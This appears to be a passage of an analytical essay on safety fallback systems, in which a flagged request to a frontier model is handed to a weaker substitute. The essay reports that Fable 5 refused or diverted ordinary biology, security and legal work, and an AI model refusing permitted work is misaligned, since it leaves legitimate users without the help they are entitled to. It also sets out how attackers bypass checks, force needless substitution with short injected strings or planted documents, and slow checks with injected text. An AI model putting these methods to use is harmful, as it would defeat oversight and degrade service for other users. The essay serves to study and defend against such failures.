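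Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the bypass was minor, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

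The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 could also produce the same result, so $H_p - H_s$ was about zero for the requests in Amazon's report. The swap could have prevented almost nothing even if the original check had caught every request. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

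There is a reasonable defence of the new classifier. A check can't know in advance whether a particular search for flaws will turn up something that Opus would also have found. It has to treat similar requests alike, and across many such requests the models do differ. Anthropic's tests in the Opus 5 system card, with safeguards turned off, show how much the gap varies by task:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
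|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 132 | 2 |
| Open-source test targets with at least a memory-safety crash | 80% | 38.5% |
| Multi-stage simulated attacks completed | 47.0% | 24.4% |

Substitution removes nearly all of the ability to write complete browser exploits, but only about half of the ability to find flaws. The June report involved finding flaws and one simple demonstration, for which the older model was good enough. Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools and weaker models, which is close to measuring $H_p - H_s$ for the requests that the jailbreak unlocks.

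Tests of the whole system support the premise for cybersecurity in general. With its check and fallback turned on, Fable 5 performed about as well as its substitute, Opus 4.8, on Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. When the check works, the system is therefore much less capable in this area than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 still has some cybersecurity ability, so it needs safeguards of its own.

### Newer models in sensitive conversations

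When a user is distressed, the developer has to compare how well the two models respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's default model, and that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour dropped by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3.

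The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of test responses that followed OpenAI's rules before and after the update:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on the AI | 50% | 97% |

The tests used high-risk prompts, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. A 27% score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations about psychosis. Difficult prompts are appropriate here because the premise concerns requests that would trigger a switch.

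The most relevant result for a user moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a direct comparison of the two models, in which clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5. If GPT-4o gave 20 problematic answers to 100 difficult prompts, GPT-5 would give about 10 to 12. This is an improvement, but a person in crisis would still have a substantial chance of getting a bad answer.

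One objection is that OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the evaluation. The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's physician network, and the results measure the quality of answers, not what happened to users afterwards. The improvement also depends on the model version. OpenAI began testing its routing system in September 2025, before the October update. If the substitute at that time resembled the earlier default model, it may have been a poor choice for someone with psychosis, even though it was called GPT-5.

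### Whether switching adds a hazard

Most safety tests cover one model at a time, but a user whose request triggers a flag interacts with two. Anthropic has therefore run its automated behavioural audit on whole systems, including the checks and fallback.

In this audit, an investigator model tries to get the model under test to behave badly. It can write the instructions, play the user, simulate tools, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and a version of it without safety training as investigators, and Mythos 5 as the judge. The main audit had about 4,100 investigations per model, some of them on real computers isolated from the outside world. The fallback study had about 720 per model, all of them conversations in which the investigator made up any tool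 results.

Anthropic compared two systems:

- **Fable 5.1 with fallback.** All the classifiers were on. Flags led to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the subject.
- **Mythos 5.1 without fallback.** All the classifiers except the cybersecurity ones were on. A flag could stop the model from continuing but couldn't bring in another.

Fallback made the scores slightly worse on several kinds of behaviour. When Fable 5.1 handed a conversation to a less aligned model, that model's actions lowered the score of the whole system. Mythos 5.1 had a slightly higher rate of disallowed help with cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to its lack of cybersecurity classifiers.

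An earlier study, in the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, found similar results. Over about 1,000 investigations per model, Opus 5 behaved worse when it could fall back to Opus 4.8. With the fallback, it scored worse on disallowed cyberattack help than Opus 5 alone, but better than previously released models.

These results look bad for substitution, since the system became *more* willing to help with an attack after the check intervened. Anthropic replies that scores this low mostly measure a model's willingness to give slight help, rather than how much damage the help could do. In an invented example, the primary model complies with 2 out of 1,000 harmful requests and does 1,000 points of damage each time, for a total of 2,000. The substitute complies with 3 but does only 100 points of damage each time, for a total of 300, so it does less damage despite giving more bad answers.

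The reply holds when the substitute is much less capable, but not when both models can do the same thing, as with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If each bad answer does 1,000 points of damage whichever model writes it, the more willing substitute does 3,000 points with three bad answers, and the primary model does 2,000 with two. Anthropic concluded in July that the full Opus 5 system was safer and harder to exploit than the model alone. The gap in exploit writing makes that plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because it didn't measure how harmful the help was.

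The September comparison also changed both the fallback and the cybersecurity classifiers. A model that has to stop after a flag has fewer chances to misbehave than one that continues, so some of the difference may come from whether the model continued. A better-controlled study would send the same flagged conversations to both models and have experts grade how much each answer would help an attacker.

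Agents could face larger hazards than the study could detect. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits have limited coverage of very long sessions, where losing Fable's reasoning probably matters most. The substitute may also be easier to manipulate through *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external test of such attacks. If a cybersecurity flag switches a browsing agent from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, the agent may therefore become easier to hijack through a hostile web page, even though it is less useful to a hacker giving it orders.

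### Related models can fail together

A substitute can have an excellent overall record and still fail on the same requests as the primary model. Software engineers studied this problem in *N-version programming*, where several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with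 those of a program they had tested extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. There were 1,255 such cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also show that the version with fewer failures overall can be the worse fallback. Version 25 failed on 97 of the million cases. Version 6 would have answered all 97 correctly, while version 8 would have answered only three, even though version 8 failed 323 times overall and version 6 failed 1,149 times.

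Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so people get them wrong in the same way. Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

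Knight and Leveson's result covers one small program, and they warned that it might not extend to others. They concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than independence predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

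Fable and Opus probably have more in common than two students at different universities. One company trains both, presumably with overlapping data and methods, so a prompt that works against one may well work against the other. A substitute from another developer might reduce the overlap, but isn't guaranteed to. In Knight and Leveson's early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and in Anthropic's tests after the June bypass, models from three developers reproduced the same exploit demonstration.

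How much shared failure matters depends on why the developer considers the substitute safer. If the substitute is less capable, a jailbreak that works on both models still yields only what the weaker one can do. If the substitute is supposed to handle a topic better, switching to it doesn't help when it mishandles a delusional user in the same way as the primary model. Shared failure is most dangerous when the developer distrusts the primary model, because two related models could have picked up the same hidden tendency in training.

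A related model may also judge the primary model's output too leniently. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, attributing them sometimes to a Claude model and sometimes to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when the transcripts were attributed to Claude, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which would rarely change a decision by itself. Shared blind spots would be more serious, but this test can't detect them because it changes only the transcript's stated author.

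### A substitute's status can change

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its fallback was the most recent Claude Opus model. Applying that rule to every subject would have caused trouble when Opus 5 came out on July 24. On the Chrome test, Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found it about as capable as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks. It took over one simulated company network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 a cybersecurity fallback, though by September Anthropic was using Opus 5 as Fable 5.1's substitute for biology and AI research.

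The case for using Opus 5 in biology is less clear than the case for Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological risk, and slightly better on some. Anthropic relied on other evidence to judge Mythos 5 stronger. In AI research, Anthropic called the two models' capabilities comparable. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 overall, and its flags for AI research cover only a narrow set of tasks, so there may still be a useful gap between it and Opus 5. But the published results don't show a gap nearly as large as the one in cybersecurity, where the counts were 132 exploits and 2.

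A substitute can also become less well aligned than the primary model when a better-aligned primary model is introduced. In June, Opus 4.8 was about as well aligned as the model it replaced. Opus 5 was better aligned, so from July, falling back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 gave users a less well-aligned model. Keeping the old substitute preserves the gap in ability but exposes users to a model with outdated training. A newer substitute behaves better and gives more useful answers, but it may also be capable of the harm that caused the flag.

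Whenever the primary model, the substitute or the check changes, the developer can test whether the substitute is still safer by sending the same set of flagged requests to both models again and comparing the answers subject by subject. No general rule such as "use the previous model" can settle that question. If the substitute now gives an attacker nearly as much help as the primary model on some subject, the developer needs an older substitute for that subject or has to refuse those requests.

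## How much usefulness is lost

A developer that has chosen a safer substitute still needs to know how much usefulness ordinary users lose. The loss depends on how many answers the substitute writes and how much worse they are than the primary model's would have been.

### The loss formula

Let $a$ be the substituted share, and suppose every answer gets a quality score from 0 to 100. The average quality that users receive is

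$$\text{total} = (1-a)\times\text{primary} + a\times\text{substitute}$$

The first term covers the requests that the primary model answers, and the second covers those that go to the substitute. Without a check, the primary model would answer both groups. The first term would stay the same, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$\text{usefulness loss} = a\,(P_f - S_f)$$

Here $P_f$ is the average quality of the primary model's answers to the flagged requests, and $S_f$ is the average quality of the substitute's answers to the same requests. A refusal scores zero, so refusing all the flagged requests would lose $aP_f$ in quality.

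Suppose the check flags 8% of requests, and on those requests the primary model would score 70 and the substitute 60. Substitution lowers the average score by 0.08 × 10, or 0.8 points, while refusing those requests, if a refusal scores 0, lowers it by 0.08 × 70, or 5.6 points.

Both scores have to come from the flagged requests. If the two models in this example average 80 and 76 across all requests, putting those averages into the formula would give a loss of about 0.3 points, less than half the true figure. Overall averages can also overstate the loss. Fable 5's check once flagged "What is protein?", which both models can presumably answer about equally well, so switching models on that question loses almost no usefulness, even if the models are far apart on harder ones.

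The calculation should include only legitimate requests, because the system is meant to give attackers worse answers. If a switch to the substitute model lasts for the rest of a conversation, the flagged group also has to include the later turns that model answers, even though no check flagged them.

### The same model with and without its check

$P_f$ is hard to measure because the check stops the primary model from answering these requests. Anthropic can measure it, since Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the two models gives scores for both on four benchmarks. The two SWE-bench tests use real software engineering problems, OSWorld-Verified tests operating a desktop computer, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses command-line coding tasks. Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8.

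| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

Substitution lowered the score by at most half a point on the first three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench it lowered the score by 3.7 points, which is 70% of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. A flag moved 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench attempts to Opus for the rest of the task, so the switched attempts lost about 18 points on average (3.7/0.209). Using the overall 5.3-point gap in the formula would have predicted a total loss of only 1.1 points.

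Some of the difference may be luck. Anthropic made 445 runs each with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so chance could shift the difference between two scores by about two points. But there are also good reasons to expect a large loss on the flagged attempts. They may involve tasks where the stronger model is furthest ahead, and Opus has to take over work that another model began.

The loss can be small even when a large share of answers is substituted. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 because Fable 5's cybersecurity check blocks this kind of task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93%, depending on how many sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. So when essentially every task goes to the substitute, the loss is about 5 points, far less than 18 points per switched attempt.

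### Independent tests in June 2026

Outside testers couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5. They had to decide how to score a model that passed some of its tasks to another model, and three of them made different choices.

Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score on its Intelligence Index. Fable 5 scored 64.9, the highest of any model at the time. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where Fable 5 still led Opus 4.8 by more than 7 points. The share was only 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of real-world work tasks.

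A blended score is a fair estimate of what a customer with fallback turned on would get, at least on that mix of tasks. It doesn't show how much usefulness is lost, because nobody knows how Fable 5 would have scored on the 8% of tasks where Opus's answer was used instead. If Fable 5 would have beaten Opus by 10 points on those tasks, the loss in the overall score is 0.8 points. If it would have beaten Opus by 30 points, the loss is 2.4 points.

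Vals AI, another testing company, also ran Fable 5 with fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason, which was a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
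|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but lowered the overall index by only 0.22 points.

The 38-point drop on GPQA is the loss from refusing without a fallback. Substitution lowered the score far less, because Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the refused questions correctly. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own run, so the loss from substitution was probably about one point, although the two organizations ran the test separately. This is the clearest evidence that a fallback is worth having. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a refused task usually scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure, so a tester who doesn't search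 for refusals could conclude that Fable 5 is bad at science.

The third test was Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts. Its tasks come from projects the experts had already completed, in fields from finance to engineering. An agent works on a virtual machine with the usual professional software, and a program compares the files it produces with a reference result that the agent never sees. The benchmark is well suited to studying substitution because each task is long enough that a flag can interrupt it partway through.

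The Batch's article reports that about 35% of the tasks triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and that the evaluators separated the tasks it finished alone from those that switched to Opus 4.8:

| System | Tasks Fable 5 finished alone | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | Not given | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | Not given | Not given |

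The figures for Fable 5 are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the overall pass rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, not 22.0%. A rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. This may be because the 35% counts every task with at least one flag, while the scores cover a narrower group. The one-point difference is half of GPT-5.5's overall lead over Fable 5, and using 15% instead of 35% would more than halve the share of diverted tasks in the loss formula.

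### Flagged tasks differ from the rest

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% mixes the effect of switching models with differences that already existed between the two groups of tasks, which is a *selection problem*. The check flagged tasks that looked like biology or cybersecurity, and these may be harder or easier than the others for any model. Long tasks also give the check more chances to flag something.

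A third model, GPT-5.5, gives a rough idea of those differences. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 24.0% overall. If 35% of tasks were diverted, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24.4% of those, so they were no harder for it than the rest. Fable 5 was 1 point behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks it finished alone, and the system was almost 7 points behind on the diverted ones. If Fable 5 would also have been 1 point behind on the diverted tasks, switching lowered the pass rate on them by nearly 6 points, and the overall pass rate by 2 points. If only 15% of tasks were diverted, the share that fits the composite score, the overall loss is about 1 point. These estimates assume that the published figures describe the same sets of tasks. They also assume, more doubtfully, that Fable 5 is as good at science, relative to GPT-5.5, as it is at everything else.

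Leaving refused tasks out of a comparison can change which model scores higher. In *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) tested the two models for the software company Tessl on everyday tasks for coding agents, without a fallback. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Those scores exclude 26 tasks, fewer than 3% of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus finished. Counting them as zeros lowers Fable 5's average to 90.3, which is below Opus's average if Opus did about as well on the 26 as on the rest. Under the same assumption, falling back to Opus for those tasks would have kept Fable 5's average at about 92.9.

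In biology the selection can be much more severe. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times when the model came out in September 2026. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to tell how much better Fable 5.1 was than Opus 5, because the samples had shrunk and the remaining problems differed in difficulty. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks about how pathogens evade drugs or immunity, and never refused those about zebrafish or mice. An average over the answered tasks therefore reflects its performance on the animal tasks but very little of its performance on the pathogen tasks.

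A better experiment would use the same tasks three times:

1. The check runs but doesn't act, so the primary model finishes every task and a log records where a switch would have happened.
2. The check acts, and the substitute takes over after each flag.
3. The substitute does the whole task from the start.

On the flagged tasks, the first score minus the second is the usefulness lost per task. The third minus the second is the usefulness lost by changing models partway. This difference could be negative if the primary model's early work helps the substitute. Each version needs several runs, since a task may trigger a flag in one run but not in another. Benchmark tasks are legitimate and can run on isolated machines, so the first version should carry little risk.

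Anthropic's Terminal-Bench comparison comes closest to this. It includes all three kinds of run, but the published scores cover the whole benchmark. Separate scores for the flagged tasks would show how much of the 18-point loss per switched attempt comes from Opus being weaker and how much from the interruption.

### Stricter checks and newer models

The return of Fable 5 in July 2026 created an accidental experiment. Anthropic had added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, so testers could run the same tasks before and after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the share of tasks that the model solved on the first attempt:

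| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services, such as law and banking | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The last row barely changes, with 243 tasks solved instead of 246. The combined score for the two software categories fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore lost roughly half its lead on software, and nearly all of that loss was in fault diagnosis. Diagnosing faults involves reading logs and tracing errors, which can look a lot like the early stage of an attack.

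Because the tasks stayed the same, this comparison largely avoids the selection problem. It assumes that nothing else about the model changed, and it measures only the loss the new classifier added, since the June version already switched some requests. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks switched. If each one lost the average gap of 20 points, the new classifier would have had to switch about half of the software tasks. Otherwise, fewer tasks switched and each lost more than the average, as on Terminal-Bench.

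By September, testers could compare Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as its substitutes. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with fallback, scores that count fallback answers as failures, and the number of affected tasks on two benchmarks. From these it is possible to work out how each group did:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 passed (86%) | 16 of 23 passed (70%) |
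| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 passed (42%) | 32 of 195 passed (16%) |

On SRE Bench, the substitutes took part in 74% of the tasks. If those tasks were no harder than the others, Fable 5.1 would have passed 42% of them too, and substitution lowered the score by about 19 points. If they were much harder, the substitutes may have done as well as Fable 5.1 would have, in which case substitution didn't lower the score. The published numbers don't show which case is true.

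Elsewhere the effect was small. Counting fallback answers as failures lowered the overall Vals Index from 67.87% to 66.85%. That drop measures the loss from refusing, so the loss from substituting was presumably smaller. Two legal benchmarks each fell about a point under the same scoring, so some legal work had been flagged too. Artificial Analysis found that fallback answers made up about 4% of the output text in its September test. That isn't directly comparable with the 8% of tasks in June, because longer answers make up more of the text.

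A better substitute also reduces the loss. In July, Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index against 60 for Fable 5 with fallback, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also in The Batch. Opus 5 also cost less, at $2.03 per task against $2.75 in Artificial Analysis's tests. Someone whose work often drew flags then had little reason to choose Fable 5. Fable 5.1 led again, 66 to 63, in the September version of the index.

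Overall averages like these may understate what a biologist loses. On tasks that both models answered, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 avoided several mistakes that Opus 5 made. In one case, Opus 5 treated repeated samples from the same people as independent and got the answer wrong. All of these results predate Fable 5.2, for which the share of answers substituted and the resulting loss may differ.

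### What the scores leave out

A benchmark normally gives a correct answer full marks regardless of how long it took or how much it cost, but the user of a fallback system may have to wait for two models and pay for both.

The extra charge depends on the subject and timing of the flag. According to the UK AISI guide, Anthropic bills for a Fable attempt that is stopped partway through the answer. If the flag comes before any output, Anthropic bills for the attempt when the subject is biology, frontier model development or extraction of reasoning, but not when it is cybersecurity. If a researcher sends a 100,000-token biology file to Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens, and Opus 4.8 takes over, at $5 per million, the input costs $1.00 plus $0.50. That total is three times the price of sending the file straight to Opus, and the researcher also pays the usual charge for the answer. Artificial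 Analysis spent about $2,200 testing Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 9% of tasks fell back, more than it had spent on any earlier model. Most of that was probably Fable's own price, but The Decoder notes that rerouted requests added to the bill.

Interruptions matter most in long tasks. If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, about 40% of such tasks will have at least one flag. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's lead over other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex, so the tasks most likely to be interrupted are also the ones where the stronger model helps most.

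On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, but on its other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. The typical interrupted run in this second group had already executed four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Many of these refusals came after the model had opened a data file, so the user couldn't have predicted them from the wording of the task. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that the work done up to that point isn't lost, though the substitute doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning.

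The share of answers that are substituted can also depend on the software that runs the model. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time inside an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time inside Anthropic's Claude Code. A company that measures the loss of usefulness in one program and then deploys the model in another may therefore see a very different loss.

### Where the losses fall

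At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A low average can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 users are biologists, the check diverts all their questions, and each answer they get is 10 points worse. The average loss across all users is 0.5 points, although 950 of them lose nothing.

In June, Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back to a safer model for most requests about biology and chemistry. The gap between the models depended on the work. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%; on the part that human experts could solve, they scored 83.9% and 80.4%. The difference was larger in open-ended research, where Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time in blind comparisons. So a student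 asking for an explanation of a lab method probably lost little, while a researcher looking for new ideas lost a good deal.

The large reduction in biology blocks in August must have helped many of these people, but when LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 afterwards, the model still refused nearly every task on LatchBio's therapeutics benchmark and all of its long tasks. It also refused to interpret some human genetic data, including data on how a person's genes affect their response to a drug.

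Results for security work are more uneven. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks in June and saw no blocks. In the same month, Fortuin and Fernandez found that the tasks it refused included checking a small web application for vulnerabilities before its release and a literature review on AI in drug discovery. Someone deciding whether to use such a model for security or biology can't learn much from an overall fallback rate, and would do better to test it on a sample of their own work.

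### Trusted access

The main remedy for people who lose this much is a *trusted access programme*, in which a developer verifies who someone is and removes some of the safeguards for them. In the loss formula, this brings $a$ close to zero for the people for whom it was highest. Narrowing the output check for everyone would also help them, but it would help anonymous attackers too.

Anthropic's programmes lift safeguards by subject. At the June launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to security organizations and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to give a few researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. OpenAI's Trusted Access does something similar for security professionals.

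This approach doesn't cover all legitimate work. Fortuin and Fernandez report that Anthropic's security programme had grown from about 50 partners to more than 150 organizations by June, but far more people than that do legitimate security work. Vetting favours established institutions, which can document their work more easily than a student or a volunteer open-source maintainer can. Someone who works across subjects may also need more than one kind of approval. A bioinformatician approved for biology could still lose the stronger model while debugging a server.

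Users approved for trusted access still face some conditions. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days so that it can detect attacks and study false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might also have to decline to use the model. Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal, so the developer still has to monitor them.

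Biology and cybersecurity programmes that users must apply to also do little for people who are flagged only occasionally. The engineers whose fault diagnosis became less reliable in July weren't necessarily doing security work, and lawyers whose tasks resemble those in Vals AI's legal benchmarks would have no reason to apply. The hospital administrator with one question about a patch probably wouldn't apply either. For these users, the loss will shrink only if the check becomes more accurate or the substitute model improves.

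## How attackers can use the fallback path

When a check flags a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a somewhat worse answer. An attacker can cause these mistakes on purpose, to degrade other people's answers or exhaust the service's capacity. In a *downgrade attack*, the attacker forces a switch to a model with weaker defences. In *probing*, the attacker uses visible switches to find the check's boundary. If the primary model itself is misaligned, it may rely on the substitute to respond predictably.

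### Causing needless substitution

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) is an early study of this problem in image classifiers. It looked at systems with a *certifier*, a program that tries to prove that small changes to a picture could not have changed the classifier's answer. The system uses the answer if the proof succeeds and otherwise turns to a fallback, which might be a simpler model or a person.

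The researchers assumed an attacker who could tamper with the classifier's training and later put a small mark on the pictures it sees. Certification of unmarked pictures hardly changed, so normal testing would not reveal the tampering. On marked pictures the proof often failed:

| Task and tampering | Unmarked pictures certified | Marked pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1% tampered training data | 91.5% | 15.7% |
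| Traffic signs, tampered training data | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| Handwritten digits, attacker controls the training | 94.1% | 0.0% |

In the last row, certification of marked pictures was 95 percentage points lower than for a network without tampering. In the first row, the fallback has to handle 84.3% of marked pictures, compared with 8.5% of unmarked ones. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per picture as

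$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $a$ is the share that goes to the fallback. They estimate that a person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a model. If the model costs 1 and the person 1,000, the average cost rises from 86 to 844. One of their examples is an app store that sends doubtful programs to human reviewers. An attacker could swamp the reviewers and hold up everyone's updates.

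Three existing defences against tampered training had little effect. Removing inactive parts of one network raised the certified share of marked pictures from 16% to 38%, and the other two defences did not detect the tampering.

These were small networks, and the checks on language models do not prove anything of this kind. But the researchers' practical advice still applies. A fallback has to be able to handle the full load, because an attacker may send it far more than the occasional difficult case.

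Later work caused false positives in safety checks on language models. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that adding a short text, about 30 characters long, could make the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needs a way to insert the text into another person's requests, such as a compromised template in that person's software. Without access to the classifier's weights, the best success rate was about 87% on Llama Guard 3 and under 16% on GPT-4o. These models are now old, but newer checks are not necessarily harder to attack, since the newest Llama Guard in the study was more vulnerable than the original.

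*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) considers an attacker with less access, who can only add a document to a collection that outsiders may edit, such as a wiki. If an AI system retrieves that document in response to a harmless question, it may refuse to answer.

Both studies measured refusals, and answering with a substitute model would reduce the harm. In the earlier example, where the primary model scored 70 on flagged requests and the substitute 60, the victim of a forced flag loses 10 points instead of 70. But the effect can last beyond one answer, because Claude's classifiers also read web pages and the apps do not switch back to the primary model on their own. A planted page could leave someone with the weaker model long after they had finished with the page.

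A flood of flagged requests also uses up capacity on both the primary and the fallback model, because Anthropic counts every attempt, including a declined one, against the rate limit of the model that ran it.

### Slowing down the check

Attackers can also slow the check down without changing its decisions. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out an analysis before approving each step of an agent's work. Text planted in material the agent reads made these checks write 13 to 63 times as much, across eight models. In the worst case, a check that normally took about five seconds took more than twelve minutes. With a coding agent, one planted file raised the time spent on checks from about two minutes per task to about an hour.

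The attack can also delay people whose agents never read the planted text. When several agents shared one check and one of them was attacked, the others waited about two minutes behind it, and the system's total throughput fell by 23%.

A time limit on the check only helps if there is a good rule for what happens when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tried two rules on ten shopping tasks, of which the agent completed five when there was no attack:

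- **Allow the action.** The agent completed six tasks under attack, but in one of them it submitted a payment that the check had not reviewed.
- **Block the action.** The agent completed three tasks, and the system blocked 34 of its 55 actions.

Ten tasks are too few to compare success rates closely, but an unreviewed payment is a problem in a sample of any size. Having a substitute allows a third rule, in which the safer model takes over when the check times out. This is better than letting the action through, if something also checks the substitute's action. But an attacker could then force a substitution just by delaying the check.

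Checks that return only a score or a short verdict are harder to slow down. One such check in the study slowed down only when the researchers forced it to keep writing past its normal stopping point. A more capable check is not necessarily safer from this attack, because it may follow the planted text more closely.

### Downgrade attacks on web encryption

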